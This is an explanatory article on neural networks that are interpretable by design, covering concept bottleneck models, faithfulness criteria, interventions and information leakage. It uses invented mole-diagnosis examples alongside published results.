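# Neural networks that are interpretable by design, and what their explanations leave unproven about reliability

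## What makes a neural network interpretable by design?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer by multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. During training, an algorithm adjusts many of those numbers over thousands or millions of examples, until the network's answers mostly match the known ones. In most networks, nobody can say what any one of these numbers stands for. A network is interpretable by design when its builders intend people to read some of the quantities it computes with, and arrange the network accordingly. This idea has many names in the literature, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats "self-interpretable", "ante-hoc" and "inherently interpretable" as equivalent.

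### Where the readable part sits

A network that classifies images usually has an encoder and a final scoring step. The encoder turns the pixels into a list of numbers. For each possible answer, the scoring step multiplies these numbers by weights and adds up the results to get a raw score, called a logit. A fixed formula then turns the logits into probabilities.

In an invented example, a network examines a photograph of a mole, and its encoder produces three numbers: 2, −1 and 0.5 (a real encoder would produce hundreds). The weights for the answer "melanoma", a skin cancer, are 0.6, 0.2 and 1.0. The logit is 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 82%. Anyone can check the sum, but it is no use to a doctor because nobody knows what the 2 measures.

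A post-hoc explanation comes from applying a separate method to this network after training, without changing the network. A saliency map, for example, highlights the pixels that mattered most to the score. Interpretability by design changes what goes into the sum. Suppose training forces the encoder to output two named properties instead, "irregular border" at 0.9 and "even colour" at 0.2, with weights of 2.0 and −1.5. The logit is 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5, the same as before, but each term now has a name, and the network computes its answer only from these terms. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes such an explanation as "inseparable from the computation itself". The encoder is still opaque, so the doctor can read the 0.9 but can't see how the network got it from the pixels.

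### Rudin's argument, and the dispute over accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for building models this way in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, final version 2019). She argues against using a black box and attaching an explanation afterwards. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. For decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment, Rudin wants models that people can read from the start.

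A separate explanation of a model cannot match it in every case, because then the explanation could replace the model. So some explanations must be wrong. If an explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, it misleads users in the other 10%, and they cannot tell which cases those are. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's outputs can be wrong about how the model produced them. Rudin gives the example of predicting rearrest. Race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a rule that uses race can imitate a model that does not. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts. ProPublica's reporters fitted a simple model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too.

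Saliency maps have a different weakness. They show which parts of an image the network uses, but not how it uses them. In one of Rudin's illustrations, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for the same photograph of a dog. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare such a map to an estate agent who says that a house's price came from the roof and the backyard, but doesn't explain how.

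"Must be wrong" is probably too strong, because an explanation can cover part of a computation correctly without replacing the whole. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Guide Labs, makes the milder and more defensible claim that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, but ordinary training does nothing to guarantee it. One of its examples is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to find a property in a network's internal numbers. A probe may detect "irregular border" perfectly in a network that doesn't use borders to compute its answer.

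Rudin also claims that interpretable models are often just as accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules predicted arrest within two years about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. The list predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A short list also leaves less room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all 130-item questionnaires will contain an error. In an earlier project on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and correcting the data improved it significantly.

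Rudin uses the "Rashomon set", the collection of all models that fit the data about equally well, to explain why models that are both accurate and readable should exist. Because data are finite, this set is often large, and a large set probably contains a simple model. Rudin presents this as a theory that still needs support.

Most of this evidence comes from tables of meaningful facts such as age and prior arrests. COMPAS is not a neural network, and according to Rudin it is not machine learning either. The 2018 evidence for images was thinner. Networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples were "approximately as accurate" as the black boxes they were based on. Rudin also concedes that interpretable models take more computation and expert time, and that some field may require a black box, though Rudin had not encountered one.

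Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on concept bottleneck models. These networks, like the one in the second mole example, first predict named concepts and then compute the answer from those alone. The survey describes a "persistent" trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which arises because the design assumes that the concepts hold everything in the input that bears on the answer. In symbols, this assumption is y ⊥ x | c, meaning that once the concepts c are known, the input x adds no further information about the answer y. If melanoma also shows in a skin texture that isn't on the list of concepts, the network either loses that information or carries it inside the numbers for other concepts, a fault called leakage. Adding concepts or making the final step more complicated can restore accuracy,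 but it makes the explanation longer or harder to follow.

Direct measurements of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability give mixed results. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared a black box with an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each input. The black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and the additive model 0.900, where AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The paper presents this result as leaning against Rudin, and the loss is real, but it is small and comes from one comparison. Barbiero (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, reports that a model can be both fully expressive and interpretable, and calls the trade-off an artefact of model design.

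The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. Rudin denies that making a model interpretable has to reduce its accuracy. Rudin and colleagues deny a general trade-off between the two, and they consider the whole process of cleaning data and correcting mistakes, where a readable model helps. Knab and colleagues describe what happens when a list of concepts leaves something out. Whether a particular network loses accuracy then depends on whether anyone has named the concepts that matter for its task, which has to be checked case by case.

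### Five conditions

Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys field-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand. This definition is deliberately broad, because a readable credit score and a readable image classifier have little in common, but it provides no way to test whether a model qualifies. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which Guide Labs first published in June 2026, gives a much stricter definition. It splits a concept into the number the network computes with and the "semantic card" a person reads, which holds a label, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words. It then sets five conditions.

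- Nativeness: the number is part of the computation that produces the output. "Irregular border" qualifies in the mole example because the final sum uses it. A probe's reading does not.
- Agreement: a person can use the explanation to predict what a change will do before making it. With a weight of 2.0, lowering "irregular border" from 0.9 to 0.4 should lower the logit by 1.0. The engineer then makes the change and runs the network. The gap between the predicted and the observed effect must stay within a stated tolerance. For a plain weighted sum the gap is zero.
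- Validity: the changes are of a kind that training covered. Setting the border to 0.4 is fair. Setting it to 40 is not, and neither is pasting a grey square over the mole if no training photograph had one, because the result would only show how the network behaves on strange inputs.
- Interpretation: the card accurately describes what the number encodes.
- Coverage: the readable numbers together account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest, called the residual. If named concepts supplied 0.3 of the mole's logit of 1.5 and a residual supplied 1.2, the concepts would cover a fifth of it.

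Nativeness, agreement and validity make up causal faithfulness, which means that the explanation correctly identifies which internal quantities produced the output, and by how much. Interpretation and coverage make up semantic faithfulness, which means that the human description of those quantities is right and covers enough of the output to be useful. A network can have one kind of faithfulness without the other. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a number labeled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The explanation gives the number's effect on the output correctly, but the label describes only part of what the number represents.

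The two halves also need different kinds of proof. An engineer can prove the causal half for a weighted sum with a few lines of algebra, but showing that the number labeled "irregular border" responds to irregular borders requires collecting photographs and testing it on them.

Under this definition, a network is interpretable only with respect to a chosen kind of explanation, a chosen set of changes, a tolerance and a coverage threshold. The mole network with the large residual would pass if its builders required 20% coverage and fail if they required 80%. Guide Labs, which built its language model Steerling-8B to this definition, calls interpretability "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and disclaims total transparency.

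### A test for the whole model

In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) propose a stricter standard that a regulator could audit, in place of the usual "we know it when we see it". They draw a model as a graph, with operations as nodes and the flow of data as edges, and divide it into pieces. Structural coverage requires a hypothesis about what each piece does ("this part makes risk lowest at age 50") and evidence that the hypothesis is true of the model, such as a derivation or an experiment. Compositional coverage requires an explanation of how the pieces combine, because someone can know the effects of age and blood pressure without knowing whether the model adds or multiplies them. They call a model inherently explainable if it has both kinds of coverage all the way from input to output.

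A regression, which is a weighted sum of input facts, is interpretable with five factors but not necessarily with 10,000, although people commonly describe regression as interpretable by nature. With 10,000 factors, each coefficient still has a clear meaning, but saying that they all add up tells the reader almost nothing. Compositional coverage then fails unless the factors fall into sensible groups. As a positive example, the three researchers explain PREDICT, a heart-disease risk model used in about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices, with 12 explanations of single predictors, four of groups and one of the whole model.

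Ordinary dense networks, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, do badly. Even a toy version with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections, and so about 10¹⁰¹ possible sub-networks to search for meaningful parts. This number does not prove that those parts can't be found, since good search methods often find things in enormous spaces without visiting most of them. Merry and colleagues claim that passing their test shows a model is explainable, but not that failing it shows the model is unexplainable.

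A concept network with a dense encoder can satisfy all five Guide Labs conditions for its concepts even though most of its computation lacks the kind of explanation Merry and colleagues require. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) instead defines a model as interpretable if a user can correctly predict its outputs. It adds that the model's variables should mean what they mean to people. A doctor could fail to predict a network's answers even when every term in the network's sum is exact.

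### What the user sees

Ji and colleagues sort interpretable networks into five groups by the form of the explanation: attribution, function, concept, prototype and rule. Some attribution networks add up a contribution from each input, while others select a few inputs and discard the rest. Function-based networks, which have explicit formulas built in, matter less for a photograph. In the invented mole example, the other designs might show a doctor the following.

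| Design | What the doctor sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Irregular border 0.9, even colour 0.2; melanoma 82% | How the encoder arrived at 0.9 |
| Similar case | The edge of this mole next to the edge of a known melanoma, with a similarity score | In what respect the two edges are alike |
| Additive contributions | Asymmetry +0.9, diameter +0.7, number of colours +0.4, starting value −0.5; total 1.5, or 82% | Why asymmetry earns +0.9 |
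| Selected evidence | Two small patches of the photograph, the rest blacked out; melanoma 82% | What the network made of the patches |
| Rule | If the border is irregular and there are three or more colours, answer melanoma | How the network detected the border |

The form of an explanation guarantees little about its content. Ji and colleagues warn that a network with a separate structure for contributions can still produce meaningless contributions, because its intermediate values may encode spurious correlations unless the designers add further constraints.

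### Faithful and wrong

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), following an international technical standard, defines a thing as reliable if it does what its users require, without failing, for a stated period and under stated conditions. For a network that gives answers, this means how far people can count on a decision to be correct under the conditions in which they use it. Faithfulness is a separate property. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), also from NIST, distinguishes explanation accuracy, which is whether the explanation correctly describes how a system reached its output, from decision accuracy, which is whether the output is right. A system can have either without the other, and Merry and colleagues write that "[a] model can be inherently explainable but wrong."

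Skin images provide a real example of this. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes earlier research on a network that distinguished harmless moles from melanomas. The network tended to rate a harmless mole as more suspicious when there were markings on the skin beside it, and its specificity (the share of harmless moles it correctly cleared) dropped significantly.

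The invented concept network could have the same weakness. If ink lies beside a harmless mole with a smooth edge, the encoder might set "irregular border" to 0.9. The final step then adds 1.8 to the logit, as the explanation states, and the network gives melanoma a probability of 82%. Every figure in the explanation matches the computation, but the 0.9 is wrong because the encoder treated ink as an irregular border.

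If ink routinely has this effect, the label is wrong and the interpretation condition fails. But a detector that is generally sound will still make occasional errors, and a single error doesn't violate any of the five conditions. Even when the network detects every concept correctly, it can add them up to the wrong answer, because some harmless moles do have irregular borders.

The concept network does help the doctor. Knab and colleagues point out that users of such a network can work out whether an error lies in the concepts or in the final step, and here a glance at the smooth edge would be enough. Rudin makes a similar point about a network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which reflects the machine used and is not part of the patient's anatomy. Rudin holds that an interpretable model would have revealed this. In both cases the protection comes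 from a person who looks and who knows better than the network. Rudin and colleagues accordingly avoid promising trust and write that interpretable models "could also enable distrust".

Some inputs are outside what the network can handle. Phillips and colleagues imagine a bird-species classifier that receives a picture of an apple. A network that compares images with stored examples could faithfully show which bird's breast the apple most resembles. Phillips and colleagues want such a system to detect that the picture is outside its limits and give no species name, which none of the five conditions requires.

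## How does a network decide through named concepts?

Concept bottleneck models compute their answers from named concepts alone. Researchers had built such systems for recognising faces and animals by 2009, but networks that predicted answers directly from pixels soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the design with modern networks and gave it its current name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020).

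### From photograph to probability

Take an invented network with only two concepts. Its encoder examines a photograph of a mole and outputs 0.8 for "irregular border" and 0.3 for "several colours". These numbers are the concept activations, and each is supposed to be the probability that the mole has the property. The second part of the network, the predictor, then computes the score for melanoma:

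logit = −2 + 3 × (irregular border) + 2 × (several colours)

A mole with neither property has a logit of −2, which corresponds to a probability of 12%. Activations of 0.8 and 0.3 raise the logit to −2 + 2.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, or a probability of 73%.

Suppose a doctor sees that the mole's border is smooth and sets the first activation to 0. The predictor recomputes the score as −2 + 0 + 0.6 = −1.4, and the probability falls to 20%. This change, called an intervention, requires no retraining and doesn't involve the encoder. The doctor couldn't make it in an ordinary network, which has no activation labeled as the border.

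Koh and colleagues write the network as f(g(x)), where x is the photograph, g the encoder and f the predictor. Two photographs that both produce concept scores of 0.8 and 0.3 will therefore both get 73%, however different they look. The design assumes that the concepts hold everything in the photograph that bears on the diagnosis. This is an assumption about moles, so training the network cannot make it true.

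The predictor is usually a weighted sum like this one, but Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network for knee X-rays, so a reader could see and change the concepts but could not check the final step by hand.

### Two losses and three ways to train

Every training example needs a photograph, the correct answer and a label giving the correct value of each concept. The concept labels are necessary only during training. An engineer can convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a penalty for each unit whose value differs from its label.

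Such a penalty is called a loss, and training adjusts the network to reduce the loss. A common loss for yes-or-no questions is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. If the mole really is a melanoma with an irregular border and a single colour, the two concept losses are −ln 0.8 = 0.22 and −ln 0.7 = 0.36. The loss for the diagnosis, called the task loss, is −ln 0.73 = 0.31.

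Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using these losses. In independent training, the encoder learns from the concept labels, and the predictor separately learns to predict the answer from the true concept values. The predictor therefore trains on exact values such as 1 and 0, but in use it receives the encoder's estimates, such as 0.8 and 0.3. Sequential training removes this mismatch by training the encoder first and then training the predictor on the encoder's outputs. If the encoder is bad at detecting colours, the predictor can learn to give colour less weight.

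Joint training adjusts both parts to reduce the task loss plus λ times the concept losses, where the engineer chooses λ. With λ = 1, the total for the mole is 0.31 + 0.58 = 0.89. With λ = 0.01, the concept errors add less than 0.01 to the total, so correcting them barely lowers it. Training may even turn "irregular border" into some other quantity that helps the diagnosis, which is one way leakage can arise.

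### Birds and knees

The knee dataset had 36,369 entries, and the task was to grade arthritis severity on a four-level scale from 0 to 3. Radiologists had also graded ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The bird dataset, CUB, had 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

| Network | Knees: root mean square error in the grade | Birds: share of species wrong |
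|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On knee images, the concept models did at least as well as the ordinary network, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match it. On bird images, all the concept models did worse, although joint training closed most of the gap. The difference is probably due to the choice of concepts. Radiologists use the ten knee concepts to assign the grade, so the list leaves out little that matters.

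Koh and colleagues also cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of scenery for training, then shuffled the scenery for the test. The ordinary network's error rate was 62.7%, against 48.2% for the joint model. Many species share each attribute, so "black wing" appeared against many backgrounds during training, and the encoder was less likely to learn to rely on any of them. The joint model's error rate is still very high, and Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary list of concepts to protect against changed backgrounds.

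The researchers tested interventions by simulating an expert who replaced predicted concept values with the recorded ones. Correcting just two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, as expected, because its predictor had trained on true values. On birds, a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes, partly because the simulated expert chose the groups at random.

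One knee model, a joint model with λ = 0.01, got slightly worse when the simulated expert corrected it. Its activations matched the true concepts poorly. High accuracy on the task therefore doesn't guarantee that corrections will improve a network. Replacing the three-layer predictor with a weighted sum also made corrections less effective, even though accuracy beforehand was similar, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

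The researchers acknowledge that their bird results are optimistic. The original attribute labels were noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had black wings in the data, every crow was labeled as having black wings. Correcting an attribute therefore gave the model a fact about the species, even when the individual bird differed, and enough such facts nearly identify the species. The simulated expert skipped attributes that were not visible in the photograph, but it never made a mistake.

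### Where the concepts come from

Expert labels are expensive and can be wrong for a particular image. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) point out that a bird photographed from behind may still carry the label "striped breast", because the label applies to the whole species. For their own experiment, they had to choose photographs that showed every concept and check the labels by hand.

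Concept labels can also come from a vision-language model such as CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) describes one such method, in which a language model writes a list of concepts for the task, a filter removes unsuitable ones, and the concept layer learns to reproduce CLIP's scores for the rest. This avoids the cost of labeling images by hand, but the concepts are then only as reliable as CLIP, which can misjudge what an image contains.

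The list of concepts can also be poor. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) notes that experts and language models usually write these lists without reference to the training data or the encoder. Some concepts may therefore fail to describe how the images vary, or may name things that the encoder cannot tell apart. For skin lesions, language models have proposed "warm to the touch", which a photograph cannot show.

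The alternative is to look for concepts that a trained network already uses and name them afterwards. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the first network's internal numbers into a different, often longer list and then reconstructs the originals from it. A penalty keeps most entries at zero for any one image. Researchers hope that each remaining entry will track one recognisable property, such as a striped wing. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) applied this method to CLIP and picked names from a large vocabulary. It warned that sparsity does not guarantee that people can interpret the entries. *Concepts from Representations* added a filter that uses language models to score the candidates and discard any that are not visible or only describe the background.

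*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) extended concept discovery to networks other than CLIP. The method, developed at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan, starts from a trained image classifier.

1. A sparse autoencoder breaks the classifier's internal numbers into candidate concepts, and the researchers remove the entries that almost never become active.
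2. For each candidate, the language model GPT-4.1 receives ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. GPT-4.1 writes a short name, which must not be the name of a class.
3. GPT-4.1 then marks the named concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images.
4. A new concept layer learns from these labels, and a weighted sum with few non-zero weights computes the answer.

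The third step is needed because a name is only a guess about what the autoencoder found. The finished network replaces the autoencoder's entry with a new detector, trained on labels GPT-4.1 assigned based on the name. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $44 for the 278 bird concepts and $12 for the 73 skin concepts.

De Santis and colleagues tuned the final sum so that, on average, five concepts supplied at least 95% of the total contributions to a score. The results below use that setting.

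| Task | Original network | Discovered concepts | Best earlier concept method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 everyday classes) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The discovered concepts did clearly better than the lists from earlier methods but still fell short of the original network, most of all on the medical task. Allowing more concepts per decision raised the accuracy on skin lesions to 75.5% but made the explanations longer. In March 2026, MIT News quoted De Santis in *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* as saying that black-box models "still outperform ours".

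The quality of the names is harder to establish. On new images, the concept layer agreed fairly well with GPT-4.1's labels, with an AUC of 0.90 for birds and 0.81 for skin lesions, but no dermatologist checked those labels. Some concepts for ordinary moles had puzzling names about skin tone, probably because the highlighting had drawn attention to the skin around the mole. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no systematic way to check whether a network has learned a concept as intended.

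The explanations can still help locate an error. In one case, the network wrongly classified a lesion as basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, largely because of a high activation for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that activation to zero produced the correct answer.

### When the list is incomplete

In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) tested networks on a task where the labelled concepts were not enough to identify the class. They took eight yes-or-no attributes of faces, which combine into 2⁸ = 256 classes, and gave the networks labels for only six. A network that detected all six perfectly would still have four classes to choose from. Standard concept bottleneck models reached 24% to 25% accuracy, and an ordinary network reached 27%.

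The simplest remedy is a side channel, a set of extra, unnamed units that carry information from the image to the predictor. It raised accuracy on the faces to 30%, but correcting the named concepts then had little effect on the answers. If the doctor sets "irregular border" to 0, the unnamed units may still pass information about the border's shape to the predictor. Koh and colleagues foresaw this problem in 2020.

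Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed concept embedding models as a better solution. These networks represent each concept with a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single activation. For every image, the network computes one vector v⁺ for the concept being present, another vector v⁻ for it being absent, and the probability p that it is present. The predictor receives the mixture p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻.

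Suppose that, for "irregular border", p is 0.8, v⁺ is (2, 1) and v⁻ is (−1, 0). The predictor receives (1.4, 0.8). If the doctor sets p to 0, the predictor receives (−1, 0). During training, the method sets a random quarter of the probabilities to their true values so that the predictor learns to respond to corrections.

This design reached 31% accuracy on the faces and 77% on the birds, where an ordinary network and the better of the standard concept models both reached 73%. It also responded to corrections far better than the side-channel model. With the full list of bird attributes, however, independently trained standard models tended to gain more from accurate corrections.

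However, the displayed probability no longer determines what the predictor receives. Another mole could also have p = 0.8 for "irregular border" but a v⁺ of (2, −3), because the network computes the vectors afresh from each image. The doctor would see the same explanation for both moles, while the predictor worked with different numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that their networks tolerated a few mistaken corrections, and suggested that even the wrong vector carries information about the answer. That makes the network more robust, but it also means information reaches the answer without appearing in the explanation.

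In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) count concept embeddings as a side channel. They measure how much a network depends on a side channel by replacing its contents with something unrelated to the image and counting how often the answer stays the same. In networks trained only for accuracy, the share of unchanged answers was low, sometimes even when the concepts were sufficient for the task.

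Adding a penalty for this dependence can leave accuracy almost unchanged. On face photographs, a weighted-sum model with a side channel of unnamed units reached 84.9% accuracy without the penalty and 84.8% with it, and the penalty shifted the large weights from those units to concepts such as grey hair. When the named concepts lack information needed for the prediction, a stronger penalty lowers accuracy more, and the engineer has to choose how much accuracy to give up.

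A complete list of concepts can also fail if the predictor is too simple. Suppose a mole were suspicious when it had exactly one of two signs, but not both or neither. The two signs would determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them could get all four cases right. On an artificial task of this kind, standard concept models scored 51%, about the same as guessing, while an ordinary network scored 99%. A side channel fixes this by passing along the missing combination. A predictor that uses readable rules also fixes it. On the task of adding two handwritten digits, Debot and Marra improved how one such predictor learns its rules, making it almost perfectly accurate with almost no help from the side channel.

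### What a correction changes

In a standard concept bottleneck model, a correction changes only one activation, which wastes information. Park gives the example of birds with a black crown, which usually have a black throat too. If a user tells the network that the crown is black, the activation for a black throat should also rise.

Park's network uses typical combinations of concepts, called latent classes, to update its other concepts when a user corrects one. In an invented example with two classes, a "dark bird" has a 90% chance of a black crown and a 90% chance of a black throat, and a "pale bird" has a 10% chance of each. From the photograph, the network gives "dark bird" a weight of 0.2 and "pale bird" 0.8, so the probability of a black throat is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. The user then confirms a black crown. The network multiplies each weight by the chance of a black crown in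 that class and rescales the results to sum to 1, giving 0.69 and 0.31. The probability of a black throat rises to 65% without further correction. In Park's experiments on four datasets, correcting concepts was more effective on this network than on the other models tested. Before any correction, it identified 72% of the birds, compared with 68% for a standard model.

All of these experiments used simulated experts who knew the right values and entered them, but real users correct only some of the errors. When Bogani and colleagues asked people to tell two species of sparrow apart, those who could edit the concepts changed 33% of the wrong activations and 5% of the right ones. About a third of them never changed anything. People were right on 88% of the photographs where they intervened and 79% of those where they didn't, but intervening made no significant difference in a similar experiment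 on fraudulent emails.

The result of an intervention means different things depending on whether the encoder was right. If the encoder mistook a smooth border for an irregular one, setting the activation to 0 corrects the error, and 20% is the network's output given the corrected value. If the border really is irregular, the same change shows how much the output depends on that activation while the others stay fixed. It does not show what the network would output for a photograph of a smooth-edged mole, because the encoder might also give that image a different value for "several colours".

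Neither use shows what would happen if someone changed the mole itself. Trimming a melanoma's edge until it was smooth would not make it harmless. Koh and colleagues make the same point about arthritis, where swelling may accompany severe disease without causing it. Entering the correct value for swelling can then make the network's grade more accurate, but producing swelling in a healthy knee would not give the patient arthritis.

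## Does a named concept mean what its label says?

A doctor who sets "irregular border" to 0 assumes that the number stands for the border and nothing else. Training doesn't guarantee this. The concept loss rewards the encoder for producing a number that matches the concept's label, but it doesn't penalise any other information in that number. The loss can also be equally low whether the encoder detects the property itself or something that always accompanied it in the training photographs. Some networks are trained without concept labels, and they can learn the wrong meanings for their concepts while still getting every answer right.

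### Leakage

Suppose that half the moles in an invented dataset are melanomas, and that 80% of the melanomas and 20% of the harmless moles have an irregular border. Knowing whether a mole's border is irregular then provides 0.28 bits of information about the diagnosis, where a full bit would settle it. Now suppose the encoder outputs these activations for "irregular border":

| True border | Melanoma | Harmless mole |
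|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Smooth | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Every activation is correct after rounding to yes or no. But each of the four numbers occurs with only one diagnosis, so the unrounded activation carries the full bit of information about the diagnosis. That is 0.72 bits more than the yes-or-no label carries, and the excess is leakage. A flexible enough predictor could therefore diagnose every mole correctly from the "border" activation alone.

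*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) formally defines two kinds of leakage using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be a concept's true value, Ĉ the network's number for it, and Y the answer. Task leakage occurs when I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), as in the mole example, and it leaves part of the reason for an answer out of the explanation. Leakage between concepts occurs when the number for one concept carries more information about a second concept than the first concept's true value does. For instance, the number for "irregular border" might also indicate whether the mole has several colours, so a doctor who corrects it may also overwrite information the predictor was using to judge the colour.

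The first evidence came from two papers in 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps of concept encoders and found that an encoder could predict a concept accurately without relying only on the features that belong to that concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that when concepts are continuous numbers, such as probabilities, the predictor can use information in them about other concepts or the answer.

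Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argued in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that this fault is part of the design. Training requires each number to hold enough information to predict its concept, but doesn't require it to exclude other information. In the worst case, one number could encode the whole image and still satisfy the concept loss.

One of their tests used Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated pictures of an object in a room. The task was to name the object's shape from concepts that carry almost no information about it, such as colour and size. A standard concept bottleneck model got 100% right. The predictor received only the concept numbers, so information about the shape must have passed through numbers labeled as other things. Those numbers also removed about 21% of the uncertainty about the viewing angle, beyond what the true concepts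 explained. The researchers chose the viewing angle because it was irrelevant to the task, so this leakage isn't limited to information that helps with the answer.

Measuring leakage is easier when researchers control the data. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which networks sort cartoon robots into two invented types, "Glorps" and "Drents", by their body parts. The researchers know every robot's true concepts and the rule that determines its type. Their score for task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the type, averaged over concepts. In a single training run, a standard concept model scored 0.052, a concept embedding model 0.098, and a probabilistic model, which represents each concept as a distribution, 0.108.

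An energy-based concept model scored 0.002 for task leakage and zero for leakage between concepts. But before any correction, the model predicts the robot's type from the image, not from its concepts, so its concept values carried no extra information. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the answer depends on the concepts.

Skirzyński and colleagues also used a test that doesn't require measuring information. They replaced the network's concept values with the same values rounded to yes or no. In the mole example, 0.9 and 0.8 would both become 1. Rounding doesn't change whether a concept counts as present or absent, so a predictor that uses only the named content should give the same answers as before. With accurate concept labels from the benchmark, rounding made no difference to a standard concept model. When CLIP had supplied the labels, rounding lowered accuracy on the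 affected robots by 11 points. Entering the true values instead of the rounded ones lowered it by 15 points, so most of that drop came from erasing the leaked information.

The same problem appeared on photographs of 25 bird species. A network with CLIP-based concepts identified 85% of the birds, while one with human-labeled concepts identified only 40%. When the researchers corrected every concept, the first network's accuracy fell to 45% and the second's rose to 71%. The bird results come from one run, but a dataset of skin lesions gave a similar contrast. Correcting every concept raised the human-labeled model's accuracy from 69% to 84%. The CLIP-based model's accuracy fell from 70% to 60% when the researchers corrected at most two concepts, and was 69% when they corrected all of them.

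### The defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. In Espinosa Zarlenga's test with only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, a model trained to avoid leakage identified 48% of the birds, compared with 73% for a model with 500 extra unnamed units.

In this account, leakage is "benign" if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the part of the network's representation without concept labels to contain all the information about the answer that the concepts leave out. Localisation requires a concept's information to be in the component that a correction changes. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty equal to the task loss computed with every concept set to its true value. Networks with large side channels usually don't respond to corrections, but the 500-unit model trained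 with this penalty responded well.

By the usual measures, the leaky model looked as interpretable as the non-leaky one. Its concept predictions were almost as accurate, with an AUC of 0.937 against 0.939. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky and non-leaky models shared 4.3 of the five, while two training runs of the non-leaky model shared 4.5. Without the penalty, the overlap was 2.0. The paper concludes that many claims that leakage makes models less interpretable are unfalsifiable because they don't define interpretability. It adds that partial explanations are still useful and that human experts often give them too.

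The point about accuracy is hard to dispute, but the comparison of weights is weaker evidence than it seems. Five large weights can match while 500 smaller ones together contribute more to the score. The accuracy gap also means that the leaky model was right and the other wrong on at least a quarter of the test birds. The 22 named concepts probably don't explain those answers. This is a problem of coverage, which the Guide Labs definition includes in semantic faithfulness, and neither concept accuracy nor successful corrections measure it. Because the predictor is a weighted sum, an engineer could calculate what share of the score comes from the unnamed units and display it beside the concepts.

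Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a network learn shortcuts, such as relying on a background, but points out that all neural networks have this weakness. That is true, but a network with named concepts can also present a shortcut under a concept's name, which an ordinary network doesn't do.

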